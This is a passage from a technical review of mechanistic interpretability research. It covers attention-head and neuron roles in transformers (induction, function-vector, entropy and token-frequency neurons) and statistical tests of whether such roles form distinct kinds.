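To find them, one averages a head's output over many prompts for the same task, giving $\bar{a}$. One then shuffles the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and replaces the head's output with $\bar{a}$. The score is the resulting gain for the correct answer $y$:

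$$S_{FV} = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $f$ is the model's output. Yin and Steinhardt average this over 37 tasks. The output of a high-scoring head carries information about the task, but the head could have gathered it from one token or from fifty. How broadly a head gathers information has to be measured separately.

Yin and Steinhardt compared function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They took the top 2% of heads by each score. The two sets had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the other five. But the scores are correlated, since the function-vector heads were typically at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and vice versa.

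The size of the overlap depends on the cut-off. The top 2% of a 144-head model is about three heads, so finding no overlap there shows little. Two random sets of this size would share only about 2% of their heads, so an overlap of 5% to 15% is larger than chance would produce. By Balogh's test, 16 heads in GPT-2 small count as induction heads, about five times as many as a 2% cut-off would include.

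Ablation gives stronger evidence that induction heads and function-vector heads differ. Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads that scored highest as one type, except those in the top 2% for the other. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced in-context learning about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads reduced it a lot. Earlier researchers had judged induction heads essential to in-context learning, partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. On that measure, removing induction heads does more damage than removing function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, though the difference shrinks as models grow.

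The two types also appear at different times. In the Pythia models, induction heads form at around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads start to appear at around step 16,000. Many future function-vector heads score high on induction early on and then lose it, but Yin and Steinhardt saw no induction head change in the opposite way. They suggest that induction is a step toward the more complicated function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, these heads may do both jobs, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention is divided. The ablation results count against this, since removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still has a large effect, but each explanation could be right for some heads.

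### Broad heads as a summary of the surrounding text

Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, explains what some of the broad heads in GPT-2 small do. In the first layer, the stream contains only the token's embedding and a code for its position, so a token's score is approximately a position part plus a content part. Because $e^{a+b} = e^a e^b$, the softmax turns this sum into a product:

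$$A_i = \frac{p_i\, c_i}{p_1c_1 + p_2c_2 + \dots + p_nc_n}$$

Here $p_i$ is the weight that position $i$ would get if all tokens were identical, and $c_i$ depends on which token is there. Gibson calls the $p$'s the head's positional kernel. Some kernels are concentrated on nearby tokens, some decline slowly with distance, and some are almost uniform.

The denominator couples the tokens, because changing any one of them changes the weights of all the others. But it is a weighted average of the $c$'s, and an average over many tokens varies little. If the tokens are independent draws and $c$ has standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the denominator is about

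$$\sigma\sqrt{p_1^2 + p_2^2 + \dots + p_n^2}$$

This is $0.5\sigma$ for a kernel spread evenly over 4 tokens and $0.05\sigma$ for one spread over 400. If content dependence is weak, $c$ varies little between tokens, so $\sigma$ is also small. One can then treat the denominator as a constant and estimate it from a single ordinary text, which Gibson calls the calibration text.

Once the denominator is constant, each token in the vocabulary makes a fixed contribution $m_j(x)$ to the summed input of neuron $j$, scaled only by its position. The total effect of the head on the neuron is then

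$$p_1m_j(x_1) + p_2m_j(x_2) + \dots + p_nm_j(x_n)$$

This is a linear summary of the text, much like a word count that gives less weight to distant words. Six of the twelve first-layer heads have similar, slowly declining kernels, so Gibson gives them one shared kernel and adds up their contributions. The query depends on the current token and its position, so Gibson fixes the token as "the" and places it halfway through the model's context window.

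Ranking the whole vocabulary by $m_j$ shows, from the weights, what kind of text affects a neuron. For one neuron, the words with the most positive contributions include "favour", "programme", "NHS" and "Melbourne", and the most negative include "color", "GOP" and "baseball". The neuron responds to Commonwealth rather than American English. Gibson found it even though the calibration text didn't activate it, and the same method found over a hundred context-sensitive neurons, including ones for astronomy, religious texts and computer code.

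Across 1,000 random texts, the estimated and actual contributions had a median correlation of 0.95 for these neurons, with about 14% of the variance unexplained. The approximation works less well for texts with an unusual share of common words such as "the" and "of". For the Bible, it consistently underestimates the contribution to the religious-text neuron. The derivation covers only the first layer and doesn't carry over easily to most current models, because they encode position by rotating the queries and keys, which keeps a token's position and content from separating neatly.

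None of Gibson's six heads is among the 30 that Balogh labelled, because the two first-layer heads Balogh labelled are not in Gibson's set. Together, the two studies label 36 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

Heads that depend weakly on context may be much more common early in training. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) calculated how much attention each head gives on average from one token type to another, such as from "was" to "October". It then replaced every head in three Pythia models with its average behaviour, which ignores the particular text. Early in training, the models predicted just as well after this replacement. Their predictions became worse than the original models' at around the time induction heads form, and the gap then grew.

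They also rank heads in trained models by how far their output departs from the average. Known in-context-learning heads come near the top, and the ranking identifies function-vector heads about as well as the ablation-style test, using a single pass through the model. A head can spread its weight widely and still depend heavily on the particular text, so the ranking separates two properties that are easy to confuse.

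### Most heads do several things

Tests for a single pattern use texts built to bring that pattern out. Oskin instead recorded where all the heads of Mistral-7B attend in ordinary prose, using passages of 2,048 tokens and leaving out the sinks:

| Where the attention goes | Share |
|---|---|
| The token itself or the 64 before it | 52.5% |
| Content words further back | 18.4% |
| Function words (such as "the") further back | 17.3% |
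| Earlier occurrences of the current token, and the tokens next to them | 5.9% |
| Sentence starts, numbers, formatting, matching quotes | 5.8% |

Oskin split this into twelve finer operations, such as reading the previous token, and asked how far each head specialises. Only one head was close to pure and 18 were mixed, while the other 1,005 spread their attention over many operations. For the median head, its most common operation accounted for 23% of its attention. With all the short-range operations merged into one family, 191 heads became nearly pure, so whether a head counts as specialised depends on how finely one divides the roles. (Head roles can also shift with the input, and a fair test of a label needs a statistical comparison with chance.)

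The share of attention an operation receives is also a poor measure of its usefulness. Oskin turned the heads' attention into simple rules for guessing the next token, such as copying whatever followed the word a head attends to. Rules based on the nearest 64 tokens barely improved a basic forecaster. A rule based on 16 heads that attend to earlier occurrences of the current word improved it more than any rule that didn't use attention, although such operations receive only a small share of the total attention. Attention to nearby tokens may still matter, because it supplies information that later layers use in ways a copying rule can't capture.

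### Mixing without attention

Other kinds of network also gather information across positions, usually through a similar sum,

$$z_j = \sum_i M_{ji}\, v_i$$

where $M_{ji}$ is the weight that position $j$ gives to position $i$. They differ in where the weights come from:

| Network | How it sets $M_{ji}$ | Depends on content |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Match between query and key | Yes |
| Convolution | One learned number per offset, zero outside a window | No |
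| Simple state-space model | Falls by a constant factor with each step back | No |
| MLP-mixing | One learned number per pair of positions | No |

A convolution combines inputs from only a small window, but stacked layers cover more, so two layers with 5×5 windows together cover a 9×9 area. A state-space model processes the text in order and keeps a running memory, which in the simplest case is $h_t = a\,h_{t-1} + v_t$. If $a$ is 0.9, a token ten steps back has 35% of its original weight, and one fifty steps back has 0.5%. This decay resembles the slowly declining kernels of Gibson's heads. Newer versions, such as Mamba, use the current token to compute how much to store and forget, so they combine gating with context mixing.

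MLP-Mixer, a 2021 image model from Google, divides a picture into patches and alternates two types of layer. In the first type, each neuron reads one number from every patch, and in the second, each neuron reads all the numbers from one patch. The first type includes a nonlinear step, so it does slightly more than the sum above.

Fixed weights are enough for many purposes. Adler and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment that replaced all but one head in each encoder layer of a translation model with fixed positional patterns without loss of quality. In a 2021 study, even random patterns were competitive. These models learned with the fixed patterns in place, so the results don't show that the heads of a trained model can be frozen. A single layer with fixed weights also can't do what an induction head does, because the earlier occurrence of the current token can be anywhere in the preceding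 text.

The number of units that count as mixers depends on the architecture. Transformers and MLP-Mixer use separate parts to combine positions and to analyse each position. In a convolutional network, a single neuron does both, so one could also call InceptionV1's curve detectors mixers.

### Mixing positions and mixing channels

"Mixing" can also mean combining the different numbers at one position, often called channels. One can write a head's output for all positions at once as

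$$Z = A X W$$

where each row of $X$ is a position, each column is a channel, and $W$ combines the matrices that produce the values and write the result back to the stream. Multiplying by $A$ combines rows, which is context mixing. Multiplying by $W$ combines columns. Every head does both, while a feed-forward layer mixes only channels.

Clancy's fluid units are closer to channel mixers, because they combine quantities that are available at the same time, such as a ball's position and speed, and need no sequence. Gibson's six heads are similar in that they also compute a continuous weighted sum without a sharp threshold, and neurons read their combined output. But the heads sum over words, so counting them in the same category as fluid units would hide the difference between gathering information and transforming it.

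Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) measured how one kind of content spreads within and between positions in Claude models. For each word in the vocabulary, it found a direction in the residual stream that makes the model more likely to say the word, now or later. In the middle layers, feed-forward layers amplified these directions up to about ten times as much as random ones, so the content spreads to later computation at the same position. The study also selected the 1% of attention heads in those layers that copied these directions most faithfully from one position to another.

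Switching off these heads changed the most likely next word at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads from the same layers. The effect was much larger when researchers planted a concept in the model's activity and checked whether the model reported it. Switching off the heads cut the reporting rate from 54% to 9%, while switching off random heads didn't reduce it. These heads function as context mixers, but the study selected them by what they copy, not by their attention patterns, so the result doesn't show whether they are narrow or broad.

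## Writing and calibrating the output

Detection, gating and mixing describe what a unit does with its inputs. Researchers have also sorted neurons by their effect on the model's next-word prediction, regardless of what activates them. If the three roles are enough, they should cover these groups too.

### Projecting a neuron onto the vocabulary

At the end of a transformer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the residual stream into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The matrix has a row $u_t$ for each token $t$, so a neuron with output weights $w_{\text{out}}$ changes that token's score in proportion to

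$$s_t = u_t \cdot w_{\text{out}}$$

This vocabulary projection gives 50,257 scores per neuron in GPT-2, and the shape of their distribution suggests what the neuron does. Variance measures how spread out the scores are. Skew is positive if a few lie far above the rest and negative if a few lie far below. Kurtosis measures how much of the spread comes from extreme values, and is 3 for a bell curve. The mean doesn't matter, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged.

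Suppose a vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, 350 of which are years:

| Neuron | Projection | Mean | Variance | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | +1 for years, 0 for the rest | 0.007 | 0.007 | 11.8 | 141 |
| Suppression | −1 for years, 0 for the rest | −0.007 | 0.007 | −11.8 | 141 |
| Partition | +1 for half the tokens, −1 for the other half | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Entropy | Bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0 | 3 |

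Gurnee and colleagues found all four kinds in GPT-2 medium. One prediction neuron raises the logits of whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, one suppression neuron lowers the logits of tokens that contain an opening parenthesis, and one partition neuron raises the logits of tokens that begin with a space and lowers those of the others.

Suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons respond when a token of that kind, such as a year, is plausible but not certain, and that many prediction and suppression neurons for the same tokens together give a better estimate than any one of them. This is a reasonable guess, but it is based on when the neurons are active, not on experiments that remove them.

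The projection leaves out any later layers that use the neuron's output. It also leaves out the final LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the unembedding. Because of this rescaling, a neuron with an almost flat projection can still affect the model's output.

### Entropy neurons

One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium has the fifteenth-largest weights of the model's 98,304 neurons, yet its projection has the lowest variance. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them probably has some effect. Gurnee and colleagues proposed that this neuron changes the model's confidence, measured by the entropy of the predicted probabilities.

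*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how entropy neurons regulate confidence. The unembedding of GPT-2 small maps about a dozen of the stream's 768 directions to almost zero, and entropy neurons write almost entirely into these directions. Suppose the part of the stream that the unembedding reads has length 3, and an entropy neuron adds a vector of length 4 in one of these directions. The stream's length grows from 3 to $\sqrt{3^2 + 4^2} = 5$. LayerNorm then scales the stream back to its standard length, which reduces the part the unembedding reads, and therefore every token's score, to 3/5 of its former value.

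| Token | Score before | Probability before | Score after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 86.7% | 2.4 | 71.8% |
| B | 2 | 11.7% | 1.2 | 21.6% |
| C | 0 | 1.6% | 0 | 6.5% |

The ranking stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.44 to 0.75.

Gurnee and colleagues tested this by forcing the neuron's activation higher. The entropy rose a lot, while the rank of the correct token barely changed. A neuron in the previous layer, with nearly opposite output weights (a cosine of −0.886), lowered the entropy. Forced activations may not resemble normal ones, and higher activation sometimes reduced the entropy.

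Stolfo and colleagues used ordinary activations. They mean-ablated one neuron at a time and measured the change in the model's loss, its penalty for giving the correct token a low probability. They repeated this with LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which blocks the proposed route. Blocking made no significant difference for 100 random neurons, but it removed much of the effect of six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. LayerNorm accounted for about 80% of the effect of entropy neurons in GPT-2 small, Llama 2 7B and Phi-2, but 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma models.

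In a more drastic test, *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) replaced LayerNorm's varying divisor with a constant, one block at a time, while continuing to train GPT-2 models of four sizes. The entropy neurons no longer had their effect. Loss rose by only 0.03 to 0.10 on text made of familiar tokens, so the models can do without this mechanism most of the time. On a broader collection, the largest model's average loss was 130, against 2.4 for the original, although the median hardly changed. The model had become extremely overconfident on a few sequences. Baroni and colleagues didn't trace this overconfidence to the entropy neurons, but such neurons could limit it.

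In GPT-2 small, neuron 2378 in the last layer accounts for most of this reduction in confidence. Stolfo and colleagues capped its activation at its average. The loss then fell slightly where the model was right and rose where it was confidently wrong. The cap also lowered the entropy of the model's predictions, by up to 70% on the second of two consecutive copies of a 100-token passage and by up to 20% on naturally occurring repeats. Induction heads help activate the neuron. Forcing the most important head to attend only to the first token lowered the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4.

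### How blind the blind directions are

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, examined the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least in each of ten models. Replacing the residual stream's content in those directions with its average changed the logits less than random changes of the same length did. But it changed the predicted probabilities several times as much as the random changes did, on average, even with the LayerNorm divisor held fixed.

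This happens because a model's leading candidates often differ along these directions, though the vocabulary as a whole does not. After "She poured the milk into the", both "cup" and "glass" are likely, and a tiny change in the difference between their scores can reverse the choice. The effect is uneven, since the total change in the prediction was larger than that from random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents.

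Xu's band is wider than the one entropy neurons write into, and Xu didn't test those neurons. Still, a second, direct route might explain part of the effect in Pythia that LayerNorm doesn't account for.

Entropy neurons can also affect which answer a model gives. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) studied prompts that contradict what a model learned in training. Ablating the entropy neurons made the model switch between answering from the prompt and answering from its stored knowledge more often than ablating any of 100 random sets of neurons did. A model's confidence is therefore harder to separate from its choice of answer than the three-token example suggests.

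### Token-frequency neurons

When a model has little idea what comes next, a sensible fallback is to predict each token as often as it occurs in general. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons that move the prediction towards or away from this fallback. If $p_t$ is the frequency of token $t$ in the training text, the relevant pattern of scores is

$$v_t = \log p_t - \text{average of } \log p$$

Adding $c\,v_t$ to each score multiplies each token's probability by $p_t^{\,c}$, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. If one token is 1,000 times as common as another and $c$ is 0.1, this roughly doubles the common one's probability relative to the rare one's.

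Stolfo and colleagues looked for such neurons in Pythia 410M by mean-ablating each last-layer neuron, then restoring the scores' original component along $v$. If restoring it removed most of the ablation's effect, the neuron had worked through token frequency. In Pythia 1B and GPT-2 small, about 60% of the strongest candidates' effect came through token frequency. In GPT-2 small, though, entropy neurons changed the distance from the fallback much more than these candidates did.

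The most closely studied neuron brings the prediction closer to the fallback by suppressing common tokens and promoting rare ones. This works because the model, on average, predicts common tokens more often than they occur. The same neuron made the model more confident on repeated text and less confident on ordinary text.

### GPT-2's last layer as a routing program

Balogh's *Darkness Visible* makes a bolder claim, that one can read 27 neurons in GPT-2 small's last feed-forward layer as a program. Twenty of them, N2123 and its companions, are active on difficult tokens. The other seven, the "consensus" neurons, are active on most ordinary tokens. In the program, strong activity in N2123 marks an exception. Five neurons then push the prediction towards common words, ten suppress wrong candidates and five detect boundaries between paragraphs or clauses. The program includes these steps only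 for exceptions. Balogh treats the other 3,040 or so neurons as unreadable.

The main evidence comes from a companion paper. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, counted how many consensus neurons were active at each of about 500,000 tokens, and removed the whole layer to see how much perplexity rose:

| Consensus neurons active | How often N2123 is active | Rise in perplexity without the layer |
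|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 43.3% |
| Four | 10.3% | 19.1% |
| All seven | 0.5% | 10.1% |

The activity of eight neurons therefore predicts how much the layer matters. None of 1,000 random groups with similar activity rates showed as steep a change in the middle column, and neither did an untrained network. But Balogh chose the eight neurons because their activity differed most between tokens that need little nonlinear processing and tokens that need a lot. A fairer control would be to run the same search on other data or layers and compare the best groups it finds.

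The evidence that these neurons do the routing is much weaker. Balogh calls the program diagnostic rather than causal. Removing the whole layer raised perplexity by 16.9%, about eight times as much as removing the 20 exception neurons, so those neurons account for only a small part of the layer's benefit. The five neurons that push towards common words supply 54% of the layer's output norm on difficult tokens, but removing them raised perplexity by only 0.2%.

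Entropy neurons offer a simpler explanation for that mismatch. At least four of the six that Stolfo and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small are also in Balogh's program, though Balogh doesn't cite their study. N2123 and N2910 are among the program's five neurons that push towards common words, and N584 and N2378 are among the ten that suppress candidates. If these neurons write mostly in directions that the unembedding maps to almost nothing, we would expect their outputs to be large but have little direct effect on the scores, and a list of the words they promote would describe only a small part of their output.

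Hedging may also explain a conflict in Balogh's results. He reports that the layer does harm when five or more consensus neurons are active, because it lowers the average probability of the correct token. Yet removing the layer on tokens where all seven are active makes perplexity worse. Suppose the layer hedges, changing the probabilities of the correct tokens at two positions from 0.9 and 0.01 to 0.8 and 0.05. The average probability falls from 0.455 to 0.425, but perplexity improves from 10.5 to 5 because it penalises confident mistakes heavily.

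The program also depends on an unstable cut-off. In the first paper, N2123 is above 0.1 on 11.3% of tokens and above 1 on 6.2%. In the second, it is beyond 0.1 in either direction on 70.9% and above 1 on 11.3%. Including negative outputs at the lower cut-off can't explain the gap at the higher one. Balogh also found no clean equivalent in two larger GPT-2 models, but he checked neurons with the same index numbers, and there is no reason to expect those to correspond across models. The two papers support a good indicator of when the last layer matters, but not yet a readable account of how it works.

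### Controllers and regulation

Clancy predicted that the output side of a network would have controller units, which direct part of the behaviour, and a regulation niche, whose units respond to combinations of output signals and then suppress or adjust them. Prediction neurons fit the controller role well. The year neuron's effect on the output is easier to describe than the contexts that activate it.

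Suppression neurons fit regulation well, because they tend to be active when the tokens they suppress are already plausible. Neuron 2378 partly fits too, since it responds to signs of repetition and then limits the confidence that repetition produces. But Clancy's example of a conflict between turning left and turning right needs a unit that identifies the competing signals, whereas an entropy neuron rescales the scores of all tokens at once. His scheme also doesn't include normalisation, so it couldn't have predicted that a neuron would act by writing to directions that almost nothing reads.

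### A fourth role, or the other end of the same ones

The best argument for a fourth role is that a neuron's input doesn't determine its effect. A neuron that raises the probability of year tokens and one that lowers it may both respond to signs that a year is coming. Both would count as detectors of similar content, but removing them would change the prediction in opposite directions. An entropy neuron's effect even depends on LayerNorm, and disappears when LayerNorm's divisor is held constant. We can predict this if we know that the unit is an entropy neuron, but not if we only know what activates it.

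However, every neuron writes something. A neuron in the last layer can write only to the output, so calling it an output writer describes just its position. Neurons in earlier layers also write vectors, but later units read them. A neuron that writes "years" and one that writes "Texas" could have the same role but different content.

These neurons also use familiar operations. Prediction, suppression, partition and token-frequency neurons add a fixed pattern to the scores in proportion to their activation, just as any detector adds its output to the stream. Entropy neurons meet the test for a gate because their effect grows in proportion to the signal. In the three-token example, they lowered the score of 4 by 1.6 and the score of 2 by 0.8. They control the whole prediction much as some neurons control an attention head, by adding an output that a later normalisation turns into multiplication.

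The second reading seems better because it explains the output-side neurons without a new operation. But it requires two labels for each unit, one for how it combines its inputs and one for how its output acts on other signals. Neuron 2378 would be a repetition detector by the first label and a gate by the second. Researchers who counted each unit only once, as a detector, gate or mixer, would have to choose between its labels, and two who chose differently would report different proportions for the same layer.

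## Distinct kinds or a continuum: how the roles can be tested

A researcher can always sort units into detectors, gates, mixers and output writers by putting each one wherever it fits best. This tells us something about the network only if some result could show that the list is wrong. Six tests could do that:

| Test | Evidence for distinct roles | Evidence against them |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps | Units form clumps, with few cases in between | Units spread smoothly between the extremes |
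| Agreement | Unrelated measurements sort units into the same groups | Each measurement gives different groups |
| Chance | Far more units earn a label than in a network with random weights | About as many do |
| Causal effect | Removing a unit does the kind of damage its label implies | The damage has little to do with the label |
| Coverage | Most units earn a label | Most units fit no label |
| Prediction | Labels predict the behaviour of units that nobody used to build the list | Labels work only for the original units |

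These tests check different claims. A list of roles could still be useful if there were no gaps between the roles, just as knowing that someone is tall helps predict whether they will hit their head on a low door, even though height varies continuously. The list would be useless if its labels did no better than chance or had nothing to do with what happens when researchers remove a unit. If the labels covered too few units, they might be right for those units, but a short list wouldn't account for the network.

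### How many labels chance produces

Researchers measure each head on a limited number of texts, so a head can pass the test for a role by luck. At the usual 5% error rate, one in twenty heads without the role passes, so a model with 1,000 heads would yield about 50 apparent members even if none had the role. If 80 heads do have the role and all of them pass, about 46 of the other 920 pass too, and about 37% of the heads given the label don't have the role.

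Each additional role gives a head another chance to pass. If researchers test a head with no role for eight roles, and the tests are independent, the probability that it gains at least one label is

$$1 - 0.95^8 \approx 0.34$$

If each of eight role tests has a 5% false positive rate and the tests are independent, a head with no role has about a one in three chance of passing at least one. A catalogue of eight roles could then seem to cover a third of a network whose heads have no roles. The probability would stay at 5% if the tests all measured the same thing, and it cannot exceed 40%, however they are related.

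The simplest correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests. With 1,000 heads and eight roles, a label would need a p-value below about 0.000006, which rules out nearly all false labels but also many weak true ones. A less strict approach limits the share of labels that are false. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) does this for learned features by giving each one a decoy with similar statistics but no connection to the answer. It reports 129 features, using a method that keeps the false share to at most 10% on average over many repetitions of the analysis, so the share among these 129 could be higher.

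Correcting for the number of tests isn't enough if the comparison itself is wrong. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to emotions, because they hadn't made this correction. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, after replacing its weights with random ones. Parts of the random network correlated with whether film reviews were positive or negative, and a probe could predict this better than chance. Correcting for the number of tests would remove the weak correlations, but not effects that are well above chance and still no larger than a random network produces. The paper therefore recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights or on a partly trained copy. In such a comparison,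 probes for neurons did nearly as well on random weights as on trained ones.

### Averages that create false roles

Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021), in *The heads hypothesis*, examined how researchers had assigned roles to BERT's attention heads. Each study had its own scores and cut-offs, and most relied on an average over many texts. Pande and colleagues replaced these with one score for every role. For each token, they listed the tokens that a head with the role should attend to, which they called the sieve. A "local" head should attend to tokens within two positions, a "syntactic" head to grammatically related words, a "block" head to the same sentence, and a "delimiter" head to the special markers that begin a text and separate its sentences. The score is

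$$\beta = \frac{\text{average weight on tokens in the sieve}}{\text{average weight on all tokens}}$$

A head that attends to all tokens equally scores 1. If a text has 50 tokens and a head puts 40% of its weight on a sieve of 5 tokens, the average weight is 0.08 per sieve token and 0.02 per token overall, so the score is 0.08 divided by 0.02, or 4.

These scores vary a lot from text to text. One head averaged above 3, enough to give it the role under a simple cut-off, but a few extreme texts had inflated the average and the result wasn't statistically significant. If a head scores 2 on nine texts and 15 on a tenth, for example, its average is 3.3, but the standard error is 1.3, so the true average could easily be below 3. Pande and colleagues therefore assigned a head a role only if a test over 1,000 texts showed that its average score was above 3, with a p-value below 0.05. They chose 3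 because it was the first whole number above the typical score of about 2.8.

They describe no correction for multiple tests, although testing 144 heads for four roles requires 576 tests per task. At worst, this would produce about 29 false labels. The real number is probably much lower, because only 1.8% of the p-values were between 0.05 and 0.95, and most were very close to 0 or 1.

The test removes the uncertainty from having few texts, but not the skew. If the head in the example kept scoring 2 on 90% of texts and 15 on the rest, 1,000 texts would shrink the standard error to about 0.12, and the head would easily pass as having a role that it performs on only one text in ten. A researcher could avoid this by also reporting the share of texts on which a head scores above 3.

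The roles also overlapped. Across four tasks, an average of 71% of the syntactic heads were also local, probably because grammatically related words tend to be close together. Only 9% of heads had no role, whereas three stricter tests left most of GPT-2 small's heads unlabelled. But 73% of BERT's heads counted as delimiter heads, and attending to a delimiter may just be how a head switches off. High coverage is therefore weak evidence when it comes from a label that most heads would get and that gives little information about what they do.

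### Clusters without preset labels

A stricter approach is to measure the units, let an algorithm group them and only then ask what the groups do. In *How Far Does BERT Look At*, Guan, Leng and Li (2020) did this for the 384 heads of BERT-large. They described each head by 21 numbers: its attention to the token itself, to two special markers, to commas, to full stops and to 16 bands of distance. They then sorted the heads into four clusters with the k-means algorithm. To test what each cluster contributed, they removed the clusters in turn and measured how often the model still answered questions about a passage correctly. The intact model scored 82.9%.

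| Cluster | Attends mainly to | Share of heads | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | Distant tokens | 26% | 79.9% |
| Diagonal | Nearby tokens | 26% | 4.6% |
| Dense and vertical | Distant tokens, markers and punctuation | 34% | 73.3% |
| Vertical | Markers and punctuation | 13% | 81.4% |

The first two clusters are about the same size, but removing one nearly destroyed the model's performance and removing the other had little effect. So the clusters capture something that the algorithm wasn't given. Part of the difference could come from layer position, though, since the diagonal heads occur in almost every layer and the dense heads mainly in the early ones.

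The evidence for four distinct kinds is weaker. When Guan and colleagues repeated the clustering on random halves of the data, about 96% of heads kept their cluster, but three or five clusters were also stable. They chose four because people could interpret those clusters. Clusters can be stable even when there are no gaps between them. For example, dividing adults into short, medium and tall gives nearly the same groups in two large samples. The largest of the four clusters also combines the patterns of two others, as one would expect if the heads formed a continuum.

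Protein models raise the same difficulty. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) applied k-means to the heads of ESM-3 and ESM-C, which learn from protein sequences. Three clusters scored best on one standard measure for both models. A second measure gave the same result for ESM-3 but was ambiguous for ESM-C, so the researchers examined the clusters directly. They chose three because dividing the heads into only two clusters tended to group heads that favour particular amino acids with heads that attend to a fixed position.

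*DeAR* (2026) analyses a model that reads images and text, using a clustering algorithm that doesn't need the number of clusters in advance. But it clusters the phrases that best describe each head's output, so the clusters represent subjects rather than operations. It labels heads with middling scores on its measure of specialisation "mixed heads". *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) also finds clusters by function, but they are clusters of tokens in context. In the small language model Pythia-14M, for example, an opening parenthesis in a function call falls into a different cluster from one in a list. This shows that the model processes the two differently, but it doesn't show that separate kinds of unit are responsible.

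The best example of two independent criteria agreeing comes from Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*. They trained a language model with two layers of attention and no feed-forward layers. At many points during training, they estimated each head's complexity from how freely its weights could change without making the model's predictions worse, which gave one curve per head. K-means sorted the curves into groups that matched the types they had assigned from the heads' behaviour, such as previous-token and induction heads. The curves contain no information about where a head attends, so the match wasn't built in.

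However, one of the types, "multigram" heads, is a leftover category made up of all the heads that fit no other type. These heads memorise common sequences of tokens, although ablating them does tend to harm the prediction of such sequences. The model is also tiny, and its heads may have had fewer ways to combine roles than heads in a large model.

### The dispute over cell types

Neuroscientists have long argued about whether cortical neurons come in types. Weis, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *An unsupervised map of excitatory neuron dendritic morphology*, treat this as a matter of degree. Suppose a population consists of two equally common types whose measurements form bell curves centred on −1 and 1. The combined histogram has two peaks only if the standard deviation of each curve is below 1. A boundary at zero misclassifies 2% of the cells if the standard deviation is 0.5, 16%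 if it is 1, and 31% if it is 2. The two types exist in all three cases, but at a standard deviation of 2 the labels would be of little use.

Weis and colleagues tested this on 32,571 excitatory neurons from the visual cortex of a mouse. A neural network summarised the branching shape of each cell as 32 numbers. Earlier researchers had divided such cells into 9 to 19 types. Weis and colleagues built synthetic data sets with 20 bell-shaped clusters, using the centres found by clustering the real data, and varied the clusters' width. They then clustered each data set many times and measured how well the results agreed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match.

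When the synthetic clusters were narrow, agreement was at least 0.85 if the algorithm was set to find the right number of clusters, but when they were wide, no number stood out. The real cells behaved like the wide clusters. Their agreement at 20 clusters was 0.63, compared with 0.62 for synthetic data with a variance of 0.5. Weis and colleagues also looked for a dip between each cluster and its nearest neighbours. Most clusters had none, but one group of cells in the fifth layer of the cortex, which send signals out of the cortex, was clearly separate.

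Nellen, Turishcheva and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to cluster neuronal function*, ran a similar test on what cells do instead of how they look. They trained a network to predict each cell's response to images, with an added training term that pulled similar cells into clusters. If types exist, this pull should do little harm to the predictions, and separate training runs should agree best when the number of clusters matches the number of types. In the marmoset retina, where biologists know that types exist, agreement was 0.96. In the mouse visual cortex, the pull doubled the agreement, but no number of clusters between 5 and 60 stood out. A stronger pull made the plotted clusters look neater but worsened the predictions, so the neatness came partly from erasing real differences between cells. Nellen and colleagues concluded that these neurons probably form a continuum.

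The answer can also depend on how finely one divides the cells. *A multimodal cell census and atlas of the mammalian primary motor cortex* found that broad cell classes are consistent across methods and species, but the boundaries between many finer types are ambiguous and differ between methods.

Artificial networks may turn out similar. The gap between a transformer's attention heads and its neurons is as clear as the one between retinal cell types, but it isn't evidence that training produces distinct roles, because the designers built it in. The informative test is whether gaps appear among the heads or among the neurons. Unlike Weis and colleagues, Guan and colleagues didn't compare their clusters with a synthetic continuum. The same comparison could show whether gated neurons, most of which lie away from their prototypes, form separate groups.

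### Ten million prompts and no preset behaviours

Shilov and colleagues looked for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B without deciding in advance what the groups should do. They ran the model on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical texts. For each prompt, they estimated how much each neuron affected the model's top prediction, whose probability is $p$:

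$$a = \left| h\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial h} \right|$$

Here $h$ is the neuron's activation, and the derivative measures how sensitive the prediction is to it. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active and matters for the prediction. They kept the top five neurons in each layer.

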